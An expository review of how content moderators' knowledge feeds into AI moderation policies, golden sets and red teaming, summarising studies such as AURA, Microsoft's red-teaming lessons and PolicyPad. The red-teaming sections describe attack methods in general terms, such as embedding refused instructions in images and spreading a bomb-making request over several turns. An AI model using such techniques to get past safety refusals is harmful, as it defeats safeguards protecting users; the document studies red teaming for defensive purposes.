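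In their July 2026 critique, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues argue that moderation involves much more than applying written rules. Moderators also discuss edge cases, hear appeals and adjust to changes in their communities. Policy-as-prompt compresses the results of those discussions into instructions for a machine. In volunteer-run communities, moderators who stop applying the rules would also lose the experience they need to revise them. Neumann and colleagues conclude that AI should only assist human decisions, partly because it can't take responsibility for them.

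They ran no experiments, and some of their objections are weaker than others. They warn that a model may put its developer's instructions ahead of a platform's moderation rules, but OpenAI can avoid this conflict when it enforces its own policy with its own model. They also argue that AI can only look backward because models learn from past language, but a newly updated policy can partly make up for that.

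Their point about lost experience is more serious, because the damage would be slow. A classifier could work well for years while the people writing its policy still remembered reviewing posts themselves. Meta checks its AI systems against the decisions of its most experienced reviewers, and it takes years of reviewing to become one. If companies stop training new reviewers, they will eventually have no experienced ones to check the software against.

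Policy-as-prompt could also give moderators more influence. A moderator who noticed the change from umbrellas to rain clouds would have to wait for the company to collect new labels and retrain a traditional classifier, but an editor could add the new code to a written policy the same afternoon. Whether moderators gain this influence depends on who has permission to edit the policy and whether moderators can reach them.

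Companies can also share written policies with each other, which they usually can't do with internal labels. ROOST hosts policies, called "policy packs", that anyone can copy and adapt. OpenAI has contributed a set on teenagers' safety, and the Christchurch Call Foundation has contributed one on terrorist content. Former moderators could write packs on romance scams or disguised drug sales, as far as their nondisclosure agreements allowed. Public packs would be a poor place for details such as drug sellers' latest codes, because the sellers can read them too.

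### What each method keeps

The invented cases show how differently labels and written policies treat the same knowledge.

| What a moderator knows | In labels | In a written policy |
|---|---|---|
| An account name can be an offer to sell drugs | Kept if the classifier sees names and enough examples | Kept if someone adds a sentence |
| A hostile joke feels different from a friendly one | May be kept, even if nobody can explain the difference | Mostly lost, apart from any examples |
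| Why an exception exists | Lost | Kept if the writer includes the reason |
| What a word means in a dialect | Lost if other reviewers outvote the speaker | Kept if the speaker can reach the writer |
| A new code has replaced an old one | Lost until the company retrains the classifier | Kept as soon as someone edits the text |
| The rule itself is a bad one | Lost, or recorded as the reviewer's mistake | Lost unless someone changes the rule |

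Labels are better than a policy at capturing skills that people can't explain, such as Miles Pham's instant recognition of gore at FanBase. A company that replaced its labels with a policy would lose information that interviews couldn't easily recover. But a policy is much better for exceptions and recent changes, and people can read it and challenge it. An AI company would probably do best to keep individual reviewers' labels, ask for a short reason whenever reviewers disagree, and add the sound reasons to the policy.

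Both methods measure success with a golden set or something like it, and a golden set can't test for anything its creators didn't know about. Suppose one violating post in a thousand uses a new code. A golden set with 200 randomly chosen violations would have about an 82% chance of containing no examples of it (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). A classifier could then get a perfect score and still miss every post that used the code.

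Including such a post may not help. If the experts have never heard about the beating at the bus stop, they will label the umbrella comment harmless. A model that correctly flagged it would count as wrong, and the experts might rewrite the policy to prevent such comments from being flagged. They could notice their error when they asked the model for its reasoning, but only if they took the answer seriously. Meta's comparison of its AI's mistakes with those of human reviewers has the same weakness, because the result depends on whose answers count as correct.

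To discover this kind of error, a company needs information from outside the golden set, such as a successful appeal, a report from the victim or an objection from a moderator who knows the town. The first version of CoPE had no system for people to flag decisions that looked wrong, and Chakrabarti and colleagues recommend building moderators' feedback and users' appeals into future versions.

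## Studies of red teaming: who does it and what moderation experience adds

A golden set can't reveal failures that its creators never thought of, so AI companies also have people look for failures. Moderators' knowledge could reach this work through testers who have worked as moderators, instructions that describe what moderators have seen, or a list of harms drawn from moderation.

### Who does the testing

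OpenAI asked more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) write in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that these experts came mainly from trust and safety and cybersecurity. In OpenAI's own account, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own as examples of what the company prioritized for GPT-4. Someone with a trust and safety background may have written policy or traced criminal networks, so it's unclear how many of the testers had ever worked through a queue of reported posts.

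Anthropic's early testers were mostly amateurs. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, told them to make a chatbot "behave badly" and let them pick the topics. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers let the workers decide what "harmful" meant, then used their choices to train a model that scored chatbots' answers. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, so a small group's idea of harm strongly influenced the data.

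Ganguli and colleagues did interview trust and safety professionals, but about how to protect the crowdworkers. Following their advice and earlier research, they warned people about upsetting material and encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate. Experience from moderation clearly changed what an AI company did here, although it changed the working conditions more than the attacks. (It may have affected the attacks slightly, since a topic that everyone avoided would go untested.)

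In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) give the best figures on how far content moderation, data labeling and red teaming overlap. Between June and August 2023 they surveyed 67 people who did at least one of these jobs, and interviewed 22. They later held workshops with 14 people to check their findings and recommendations. Of the nine survey respondents who red teamed, four also moderated and labeled, one also labeled, and four only red teamed.

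Four of the nine red teamers also moderated, but the sample is too small to give a reliable percentage. Even if it were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%. It wasn't random, because companies and participants passed the survey on to people they knew. To protect respondents, Zhang and colleagues also avoided asking who employed them, so all four could have worked on the same team. The overlap looks much smaller among the 51 moderators surveyed, of whom 24 also labeled data and only four red teamed.

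Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red teamed AI systems or worked closely with people who did. *Organization Matters*, their paper, mentions moderators of AI-generated content among the interviewees, but its list of their jobs includes only red teamers, engineers, product managers, researchers and outside experts. More than half of the interviewees had been red teaming for less than a year. One company had recruited unusually aggressive users to work alongside its professional testers. Such users may know tricks that moderators have not caught.

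### Whether moderators find more

Some of the red teamers Zhang and colleagues interviewed used skills that moderators also use. One, whose job included moderation, read white supremacist blogs to learn how people wrote there, then went through the material with colleagues. A moderator who handles hate speech would already know some of that vocabulary, but this tester learned it by reading, and someone who had never been a moderator could presumably do the same with enough time.

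Microsoft's experience is a reason to expect old tricks from social media to be useful in red teaming. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. One model that accepted images usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when the testers put the instructions in an image. Social media users had been hiding text in images for years, so an experienced moderator would probably have tried this early. Microsoft's testers found it anyway, after trying various other techniques.

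Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a study of phishing websites that got past a classifier, where scammers had used methods such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. A fraud moderator may know dozens of tricks like these that a tester with a computer science degree might overlook because they are so crude.

Experience can also make testers worse. One person told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to harmful content can cloud a reviewer's judgement. A researcher in Ren and colleagues' study said that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to attack it in predictable ways. Moderators might have a similar problem with conversations, since they are used to judging finished posts. For another interview study, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues spoke to a researcher who had studied attacks spread over several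 turns. A model may refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions but provide them gradually if the user hides the purpose. People who investigate grooming would recognize this approach, but a moderator who sees one message at a time might not think of it.

None of these studies compares what moderators and other testers find. Ganguli and colleagues collected their data anonymously and didn't know the crowdworkers' expertise, so they couldn't examine whether it affected the attacks. OpenAI considers professional background when it chooses testers, but Ahmad and colleagues don't report results by background. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's automated attacker beat human red teamers on one set of tests, but the results don't separate the humans by background.

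The idea that moderators find failures other testers miss is therefore still an assumption. To test it, researchers could give former moderators, security specialists and people with neither background the same model, the same kinds of harm and the same number of hours. They would need to count distinct failures, not just successful attacks, because a tester who succeeds 50 times with the same disguised spelling has found only one problem. People who hadn't taken part would also need to judge which failures a real abuser would be likely to exploit.

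### What the instructions change

Moderators who never test a model could still help write the testers' instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which involved manual testing. It identifies 13 ways in which the instructions and the surrounding arrangements varied, including length, worked examples, definitions of harm and the testers' expertise.

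They then ran an experiment with instructions that five organizations, including Anthropic and Meta, had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed added a specific poison.

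The same model wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them against each of five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model judged whether the attacks had worked, and 20,812 of the results were usable.

| Feature of the instructions | Versions compared | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad / narrower / most specific | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
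| Length | Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Feffer and colleagues estimate that the instructions accounted for nearly as much of the variation in success as the target model did. They found similar patterns when they used a more advanced model as the attacker or the target. So if a company reports that its testers found few problems with self-harm, readers need to know what it asked the testers to look for.

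The result for worked examples is encouraging for moderators, who have plenty of cases to offer, but it is less certain than it looks in the table. Feffer and colleagues compared instructions that already had examples with instructions that didn't, rather than adding or removing examples themselves. With only five original documents, some other difference between them could explain the result. The same is true of the result for definitions.

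They did deliberately vary how detailed the instructions were, and the effect depended on the type of harm. For psychological harm, attacks from the most specific instructions succeeded more often than attacks from the broadest (22.7% against 20.7%), but for physical harm they succeeded less often (12.5% against 14.6%). One likely reason is that developers guard well-known dangers such as poisons more heavily. A moderator's tip might be most useful where developers haven't thought to add any protection, as with a drug offer hidden in an account name.

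All the attackers were AI models, and Feffer and colleagues kept the level of expertise fixed. An experienced moderator might ignore bad instructions or fill in what was missing, which would make the wording matter less. A moderator could also follow a narrow instruction and never mention the more serious problem they had in mind.

### Where the categories of harm come from

AI companies usually decide what to test before the testers arrive. At OpenAI, internal teams set the first priorities based on what the new model can do, how people are likely to use it and which content policies have caused problems before. Outside testers can then narrow or broaden the list. Moderators' knowledge could easily enter the process through the record of past policy problems, although Ahmad and colleagues don't say who compiles it. At Microsoft, the red team works with the company's Office of Responsible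 AI to define categories of harmful content.

Some of the Chinese testers had much less freedom. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online content and public opinion. The expert wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of the terms. At a large social media company whose AI wrote comments under users' posts, four testers divided up a similar list. They met to coordinate, but discussed only the keywords they had been given.

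The monitoring firms may well employ people who review posts, so a list like this could contain some of what moderators know. But like a label, it would leave out the context. In the invented umbrella case, a tester who found "umbrella" on the list wouldn't know which sentences about umbrellas were threats, and would have no reason to try a rain cloud.

Many testers and researchers also use ready-made collections of harmful prompts. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had created or reused such datasets, prioritizing those whose work others often downloaded or cited. All 22 had a background in computer science. The ten who reused datasets often adopted the datasets' definitions of harm. One of them used a dataset of more than 100 harmful actions and found that most were rewordings of the same few.

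Another interviewee built a dataset from real conversations. He used OpenAI's moderation classifier to pick out harmful prompts, then kept those whose answers a second classifier labelled unsafe. Reviewers' labels help train classifiers like these, so some of the reviewers' judgement may reach red teaming indirectly. But the dataset would leave out any coded threat that the classifiers missed.

Researchers who create their own datasets also decide whose concerns to include. One team studying stigmas asked people for examples and read papers, then kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. None of the 22 interviewees had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, though one thought that researchers in the humanities and social sciences would be more sensitive to certain ideas. Only three interviewees worked in industry,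 so companies' red teams may consult more widely.

Gillespie and colleagues think AI companies are repeating the early history of content moderation. The categories of harm are very similar, including hate speech, self-harm, terrorism and child abuse. Social media companies first asked their own engineers and other employees to judge harmful posts, sometimes by the rule "Feel bad? Take it down", and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. AI companies also make many of these judgements privately, with staff who don't reflect the range of people using their products.

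The essay's second parallel concerns labor. AI companies are starting to outsource red teaming, often abroad, as platforms did with moderation. In-house testers have more secure jobs, but they may find it hard to refuse the work or raise concerns in public.

Gillespie and colleagues say their essay isn't based on a particular empirical study, so it is an argument from history and their earlier work. That history is a good reason to look for the same blind spots in AI testing. But companies can copy a category such as "self-harm" without learning anything from the people who enforced it.

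### Getting a problem fixed

OpenAI's procedure gives outside testers a fairly direct way to influence the company's rules. The testers usually record the prompt, the model's answer, the kind of harm and how serious it is, and may add notes on how they judged the risk. A moderator could use those notes to explain why an account name looked suspicious. After the tests, staff check whether an existing policy covers each example. If none does, they decide whether to write a new policy or change how they want the model to behave.

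OpenAI also turns some discoveries into automated tests. Outside testers of the image generator DALL-E 3 found gaps involving misinformation, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on some of theirs, and a classifier checked whether the system refused or sufficiently rewrote the requests that broke the rules. The company can rerun tests like these long after the original tester has left, but the tests could become outdated without anyone noticing, because GPT-4 would keep producing variations on slang that people had stopped using.

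Testers had a harder time in several of the organizations Ren and colleagues studied. The researchers name three obstacles. The first is organizational resistance, where a company refuses to make the changes that a finding calls for. Eleven interviewees described testing that began only after developers had built the software, when changes were expensive. At one company, the boss hinted on the fifth day that the testers should let the developers defending the system win.

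Another team showed that it could switch off a weather system's sensors and make the system produce false disaster reports. Managers first thought the false reports might make good publicity on social media. Once they understood how serious the flaw was, they were furious and ordered the testers to stop. The developers could not fix the flaw without changing the system's basic design.

Ren and colleagues use the term "organizational inertia" for when testers find little because of how the company has set up their work. One manager told testers to use their imaginations and avoid methods already described online, on the assumption that engineers would have fixed those. Such a rule would remove much of moderators' advantage, since a lot of what they know is old tricks that people still use. The researchers call the third obstacle "organizational mediocracy", in which a company fixes only enough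 to avoid trouble with regulators. An engineer at an online retailer said it would "aim to be the second least" compliant company.

The same engineer said companies had hired large outside teams to label harmful AI output because their own staff could not review it all. These reviewers are the closest thing in the study to frontline moderators. They see far more of a model's bad answers than a small red team can, but Ren and colleagues report no conversations between the two groups. A company could start by having the reviewers flag answers that surprise them and sending those to the red team each week.

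Outside expertise, including that of moderators, may also need adapting before it helps. The developers of a therapy chatbot asked for advice from psychologists, who had little experience of how people talk to a chatbot. Users often felt confused or dissatisfied when the standard questionnaires came from an AI, so the developers shortened them.

Testers also need enough influence for others to take their findings seriously. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Microsoft's red team has far more standing, but it identifies risks and leaves the fixes to product teams.

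Ren and colleagues' interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. The interviews averaged 46 minutes, some examples involve broken software more than harmful content, and the keyword lists partly reflect Chinese regulation.

### What the work does to testers

Moderators mostly look at harmful material that other people made, whereas red teamers help to make it. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call the red teamers' work "interactional labor". A tester imagines being an abuser, writes what the abuser would write, documents the result and then starts again. Pendse and colleagues argue that this work can cause guilt and shame on top of the distress of seeing the material.

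Some of their evidence is by analogy. In one virtual reality experiment, people gave electric shocks to a simulated learner and became stressed even though they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker when she communicated only by text, as chatbots do in much testing.

*AURA* has more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. They call this moral injury, meaning distress at acting against one's own values. But the 14 participants in the later workshops found moral injury to be among the three least accurate of the 11 problems. Only one of them described themselves as an AI tester, so most were judging from other kinds of work.

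Anthropic's crowdworkers generally enjoyed red teaming, perhaps because they chose their own topics and could stop after five conversations. Red teamers in the *AURA* survey spent a median of 15 hours a week on harmful content, while most respondents spent 30 to 40. A former moderator might welcome the shorter hours, or might find that writing abusive text brings back memories of what they saw in their old job.

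Some testers protect themselves by using prompts someone else wrote. One told Zhang and colleagues that it was reassuring not to have come up with the words. But testers who only run a prepared list can't use their own knowledge of abuse. Moderators could write the list, but then they would have to imagine the attacks themselves.

Companies don't always divide this burden fairly among workers. At one Chinese company, men who were uncomfortable testing AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the job to women, whom they thought less likely to quit. An interviewee in the *AURA* study said that well-being sessions were not for vendor staff. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote *AURA*, the essay by Gillespie and colleagues and the paper by Pendse and colleagues, so their shared concern about testers' health is not fully independent.

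Red teams must also decide who tests which kind of abuse. Several people in the *AURA* study valued colleagues with different skills, such as a video editor who could spot fakes. One tester divided the work by each person's strengths. The same tester warned against "a team full of white guys", but added that repeatedly seeing insults about one's own group could do lasting harm. The Black trust and safety staff whom Anika Collier Navaroli interviewed faced a similar problem, because colleagues kept asking them to judge racist content.

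Few people in the *AURA* study saw a clear path to red teaming, although it looks like a natural next job for an experienced moderator. Most regarded content work as an entry-level job that might lead to user experience design, project management or software development. One said the only way to advance was to learn a new skill and leave. Zhang and colleagues recommend clearer career paths and conferences where content workers can meet people from other teams. A workshop participant replied that they would be less likely to attend because the time would come out of their assigned production hours.

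## Design trials: methods for drawing out moderators' knowledge

Moderators' knowledge often reaches other teams because someone happened to hold a meeting or change jobs. A few projects have set out to collect practitioners' judgement and put it into an AI product or policy. The most detailed one involving moderators studied volunteers who run online communities, not vendor staff. The others worked with fire commanders, doctors, therapists and lawyers, so it's partly a guess how well their methods would suit a moderator with a queue to clear.

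### Thirteen communities and one product

Since 2017 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has offered software called Perspective API that scores comments for qualities such as toxicity. Users often complained that these general scores missed harms specific to their communities. Language models let each community supply its own rules, but Jigsaw didn't know what a community's members would consider a good decision, and hadn't been able to find out by interviewing individual users. It therefore worked with ReD Associates, a research consultancy, on a new study. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Collective Intelligence Online*, a case study for EPIC, a conference on ethnography in industry.

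The team studied 13 communities on Reddit, Discord, Slack, Mastodon and Bluesky, and spent two to four hours with each of 39 people (26 moderators and 13 ordinary members). Volunteer moderators like these can write and bend their own rules, unlike a vendor's reviewers. Many were wary of AI research, so the researchers joined the communities' chats and followed their customs before asking for interviews.

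The researchers treated moderation as a system made up of members, moderators, rules and software, so they interviewed people with different roles in the same community. They found disagreements that a single interview would have missed. Members and moderators sometimes differed about what their community was for, and two moderators could reach different conclusions from the same evidence, depending on their standing in the group.

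Four exercises helped bring out what moderators couldn't easily explain. The researchers watched moderators discuss cases in their private channels, asked them to go through one real decision step by step, had them map how they had developed as moderators, and compared each community's official rules with what people did.

The comparison with official rules showed that all 13 communities had some time or place where they relaxed the written rules, such as a "Promo Friday" for people who wanted to advertise their projects. A Discord group about UFOs banned personal attacks but had a channel for resolving conflicts, where members insulted each other for hours. Moderators allowed this but still removed racist slurs and bullying. An AI company that copied the group's written rules would get the ban on personal attacks without the exception for that channel.

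Reviewing particular decisions showed how much moderators relied on information outside the post. In a Reddit community about gender, someone posted a long personal story containing the phrase "I'm a real woman", which could have been a statement of identity or an insult to trans women. A moderator looked up the user's history, found activity in anti-trans communities, and removed the comment and the user. In another subreddit, a senior moderator removed "snitches get stitches" even though the poster clearly didn't intend violence, because the phrase had started fights there before.

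Abonizio and colleagues distinguish "shielding" (removing harmful posts and people) from "shepherding" (coaching well-meaning members who get something wrong). For example, one moderator muted two regulars who were fighting, then messaged each to find out what had happened. Many moderators found shepherding the most meaningful part of the job. Their experience with it could also be very useful for a model behavior policy, because these volunteers have practice deciding what to say to people, while vendor moderators mostly decide what to remove.

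Nine moderators then spent two days in person with Jigsaw's product managers and engineers. On the first day the moderators compared their hopes and fears about AI. On the second they designed tools and tried a prototype. When researchers had asked moderators directly about AI, most had suggested only better versions of existing tools, such as faster filters. At the workshop, moderators were instead asked what was hard about the work and who or what helped. Several independently sketched a summary of a user's history, showing when the user joined, recent posts, past penalties and other communities.

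Jigsaw's prototype had one field for past posts and another for the community's rules, so moderators could reword a rule and see what changed. This made them less anxious about automation. The finished product, Customizable Attributes, uses Google's Gemini models to score how well a comment fits guidelines written in ordinary language. Jigsaw tested it with a large community platform, but because it was worried about misuse, it deployed the tool with professional trust and safety teams instead of volunteers like those who had helped design it.

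The product seems to capture much less than the research did. A score for how well a comment fits the guidelines would have helped little with "I'm a real woman", where the decision depended on the user's history. Abonizio and colleagues acknowledge that the tool does little to support shepherding. Jigsaw had also been experimenting with flexible classifiers before the fieldwork, so the moderators may have refined the idea more than they changed it. The case study gives no accuracy figures and doesn't compare the product with one built from ordinary interviews.

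### Going back through one hard case

The step-by-step exercise resembles the critical decision method, an older technique that Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s by interviewing fire commanders. Commanders under time pressure often recognize a situation and take the first workable action without comparing alternatives, so asking why they preferred one option to another may reveal little. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes taking the expert back through a real incident instead, asking what they noticed and how their understanding changed.

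The interviewer goes over the same incident four times. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) calls these passes sweeps. The table shows the four sweeps for the poppy video, with invented answers.

| Sweep | What the interviewer does | What the moderator says |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Asks for a difficult case and listens to the whole story | They almost approved a flower video, then deleted it because of the account name |
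| Timeline | Tells the story back and asks for corrections | They had in fact read the comments before they noticed the name |
| Deeper questions | Asks what they saw, expected and wanted to know at each turning point | Three people had asked about postage, which nobody asks about a garden |
| "What if?" | Changes the facts, or asks what a beginner would have done | They would have deleted the video under any account name; a beginner would have watched the flowers and approved it |

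An AI team that stopped after the first sweep would add a rule about account names and miss every seller whose account name looks innocent. The later sweeps show that the comments mattered more. The last sweep also produces test cases that a red team or classifier team could use straight away, such as the same video from an account called "Rose's Garden".

Klein and MacGregor look for mistakes and for incidents in which experience made a difference. They prefer incidents from the past three months, though they found that people still remembered dramatic ones clearly after a year or more. A burning building is much easier to remember than a flower video, and Dave Willner doubts that moderators can explain an ordinary decision even the next morning. Interviews with moderators would probably work best on the day of the decision, with the post still on the screen.

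*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) includes a shorter version for people with little time, which starts with the expert's most recent problem. As an example of what official documents omit, Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the downtown buildings were visible. He doubts that anyone would allow such a rule into a formal procedure. Experts also have shortcuts that break the official rules, so a vendor's moderator would need a promise of confidentiality before describing theirs.

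The interviewer needs to know the work fairly well, which could be a problem for an AI team that has never moderated anything. The method is still an interview, so it can miss the habits that the engineers Diana Forsythe studied missed because they seldom watched experts at work. Experts may also misremember their reasons or invent better ones afterwards. Brown and colleagues reply that the method aims to understand how someone reached a decision, not to establish whether it was correct. An AI company needs to know both, and it could check the reasons by putting the "what if" cases into the moderator's queue a few weeks later and seeing whether the decisions matched the interview answers.

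There is good evidence that methods of this kind help people learn. Brown and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 studies of training based on cognitive task analysis, the family of methods that includes this one. The average benefit was 0.87 standard deviations, so if scores followed a bell curve, the average trainee would do better than about 81% of people in the comparison groups. This doesn't show that the method would improve a moderation policy or a classifier. The nearest example to software is *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases*, which used the method with ten specialists to inform the design of a decision-support tool for doctors.

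### From hard cases to rules for a model

K. J. Kevin Feng of the University of Washington and colleagues have worked to bring experts' judgement directly into model behavior policies. Their first proposal, *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), borrows from courts that decide new cases by comparing them with old ones. People who disagree about a general principle may still agree about a particular case.

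The researchers began with 33 requests for legal advice, many from Reddit. In six workshops, 20 legal experts considered five kinds of response an AI could give, from refusing to answer to giving specific advice, and discussed which facts would change their choice. One request came from the owner of a mobile game company that sold users' data. The experts wanted to know where the company operated and whether any players were children.

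GPT-4 then wrote new versions of each request by changing one of these facts at a time. The plan was for members of the public to correct the new cases and rate the responses, so that an AI system could look up similar cases when handling an unfamiliar one.

This method would suit moderators' exceptions well. In the invented umbrella case, a moderator might say that the answer depends on whether the commenter is a friend and whether they mention a day. A model could write dozens of versions from those two facts, but it wouldn't include a rain cloud unless the moderator also mentioned that people change their codes. Nicholas Caputo, who has since begun working with the team, argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that detailed cases could guide a model more precisely than an abstract principle. This advantage is still theoretical, because *Case Repositories* proposes a process but doesn't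 test it against a written policy.

The team next observed experts writing rules for OpenAI. Between January and April 2024, the company and outside researchers held 19 online workshops with nine mental health experts, almost all with doctorates in clinical psychology. The experts sorted examples of what users might ask, then drafted and voted on rules for the answers. Feng, Cheong and colleagues report in *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (2024) that examples led to better suggestions. One expert kept seeing the same mistake in the model's answers and concluded that it "needs to be a rule".

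The experts had no model that followed their draft, so they couldn't see what their rules did. They also spent much of their time on wording, which a policy editor could have handled later. The researchers don't trace whether any of the rules reached ChatGPT.

Feng's team then built PolicyPad, a shared document connected to a language model that follows the group's current draft policy. Experts can open an example conversation, change a rule and have the model answer again. They can also rewrite the answer, and a second model suggests a rule that would have produced it. This could help people who can recognize a good answer but struggle to explain what makes it good.

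Suppose a group of moderators tests how a model responds when a worried parent pastes the umbrella comment into a chatbot. The model replies that the comment sounds like friendly advice about the weather. The moderators edit the answer so that the model asks who wrote the comment and whether anything has happened locally, and PolicyPad suggests a rule to ask for context before calling a remark harmless.

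Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) tested the PolicyPad tool with 10 mental health experts and 12 legal experts in eight small groups. Each group spent 25 minutes writing a policy with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a simpler version, and the researchers varied the order. The simpler version had the same editor and model but lacked the built-in conversations, suggested rules and checklist for judging the policy.

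| Result | PolicyPad | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Rules not found in existing policies | 40 | 10 |
| Share of all rules written | 51.9% | 18.2% |
| Typical rating for important content, out of 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Typical agreement with the policy, out of 5 | 4 | 4 |

The existing policies included OpenAI's Model Spec and an earlier version of Claude's constitution. One group of lawyers wrote that a model should answer "what can I do" questions but refer "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. Some therapists wanted the model to use motivational interviewing, a counseling technique, but not with someone in immediate danger. Moderators often know of exceptions like this too.

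The difference in new rules is large, but some of it may come from the second model rather than the experts. The experts accepted every rule that PolicyPad suggested, including some they considered imperfect, and the simpler version made no suggestions. It was also difficult to decide which rules were new. GPT-4.1 first removed rules that seemed familiar, and two members of the research team judged the rest. Their kappa was only 0.41 before they discussed their disagreements.

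New rules aren't necessarily better. When experts rated another group's policies, their ratings showed no significant difference between the two versions. They rated the text, not the safety of answers from a model that followed it. Several participants saw the model improve as they edited, but the study didn't measure this. Participants also rarely challenged one another, so a group's policy could contain a mistake that one member had noticed but was too polite to mention.

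### What each method keeps and costs

The methods capture different things, and only some have been tested in a comparison. None of these projects measured how quickly its results would go out of date, so the estimates of that are inferences from how the methods work.

| Method | What it captures best | Experts' time | What goes stale first | Tested against an alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
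| Community study and workshop | Exceptions, context and trends | 2–4 hours for each of 39 people, plus two days for nine | Observations of a fast-growing community | No, only described |
| Critical decision method | Reasons and the clues behind them | About 100 minutes each in one study | Clues that offenders learn to hide | Related methods were, for training people |
| Case repository | Examples, and facts that change the answer | One workshop for each of 20 experts | Old cases that look like current ones | No, only proposed |
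| PolicyPad | Rules and exceptions for a model's answers | 90 minutes for each of 22 people | Rules written for an older model's mistakes | Yes, for new rules and experts' ratings |

The 100-minute figure comes from a study of emergency commanders that Brown and colleagues describe, in which 31 people gave 51 hours of interviews. According to *Insights on Public Health Professionals Non-technical Skills in an Emergency Response*, interviews stop adding much after five or six experts, which would mean about ten hours of interviews. But moderators who handle drug sales in Portuguese may know little about grooming in Tamil. Six interviews for each combination of ten kinds of abuse and five languages would take about 500 hours, before any analysis.

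Watching private channels is the best of these methods for spotting trends, because researchers can see a new code as moderators start discussing it. The critical decision method relies on past cases, so it would find the code only after it had caused a difficult one. A group using PolicyPad could add the code within minutes, but only if someone in the group knew it. The golden-set loop, in which policy experts compare their labels with a model's, is quicker than any of these but usually draws on what the policy team already knows. A company could combine methods by interviewing a few moderators about cases that fooled them, then having the same moderators test the resulting rules on a model.

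Feng's team paid each expert $150 for the 90-minute PolicyPad session, while OpenAI and its data partners handled payment for the earlier workshops. The EPIC case study doesn't report what its moderators received. The published quotations identify people only by a number or as a "community moderator". Anonymity would protect a vendor's moderator who had signed a nondisclosure agreement, but would leave them with no proof of their contribution when they applied for a job at an AI company.

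### Helping to build a replacement

Experts who explain their work thoroughly could make it easier for a company to replace them. Feng and colleagues give the example of a therapist who writes a policy that reproduces how they treat clients, which allows the AI to offer a cheaper substitute. Feng and colleagues argue, however, that taking part gives experts a say in what the AI does. Therapists can write rules that stop a model from imitating therapy and refer people to a human therapist instead, as several groups in the study did.

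This reply is much weaker for moderators. A therapist's policy can protect therapists' jobs and still be good for users, but a company usually wants a moderation policy so that software can make the same decisions as its reviewers. OpenAI listed less work for human moderators among the benefits of using GPT-4 for moderation. Moderators could write a rule that sends difficult cases to a person, but the company could delete it as soon as the model improved. Feng and colleagues also hope that professional bodies such as the American Psychological Association will host sessions, which would give therapists some collective influence, but vendor moderators seldom have anything comparable.

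Another reply is that interviews can show which parts of a job AI should leave to people. Brown and colleagues suggest using them to find judgements unsuited to automation, and to direct AI toward supporting tasks such as sifting information. The volunteers in the EPIC study wanted a similar division, with software gathering a user's history and people doing the coaching. But unlike a vendor's moderators, they didn't depend on moderation for a wage, and they had some control over whether their communities adopted the tools.

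Refusing to help wouldn't necessarily save a moderator's job, because a company can train a classifier on past decisions without asking anyone to explain them, though the classifier might be worse. Moderators would gain more from helping if the company told them how it would use their answers and paid them to return every few months to correct the policy. The company would need those visits anyway to keep up with new codes, although this work would employ far fewer people than a review queue does.

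## Case reports: outsourced safety work and the loss of moderation teams

Some labelers and moderators have already helped build software that does part of their job, usually without being promised paid work correcting it later. Journalists have reconstructed several of these cases from internal documents and interviews with workers. Their reports cover vendor staff, whom company documents seldom mention, and what happened when the vendor's contract ended or the moderation team was disbanded.

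### The labelers behind ChatGPT's filter

In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, a San Francisco vendor with workers in Kenya, according to Perrigo's (2023) TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. OpenAI wanted a classifier that could recognize toxic text. The classifier would check ChatGPT's answers before users saw them, and could also help remove toxic text from the training data of later models.

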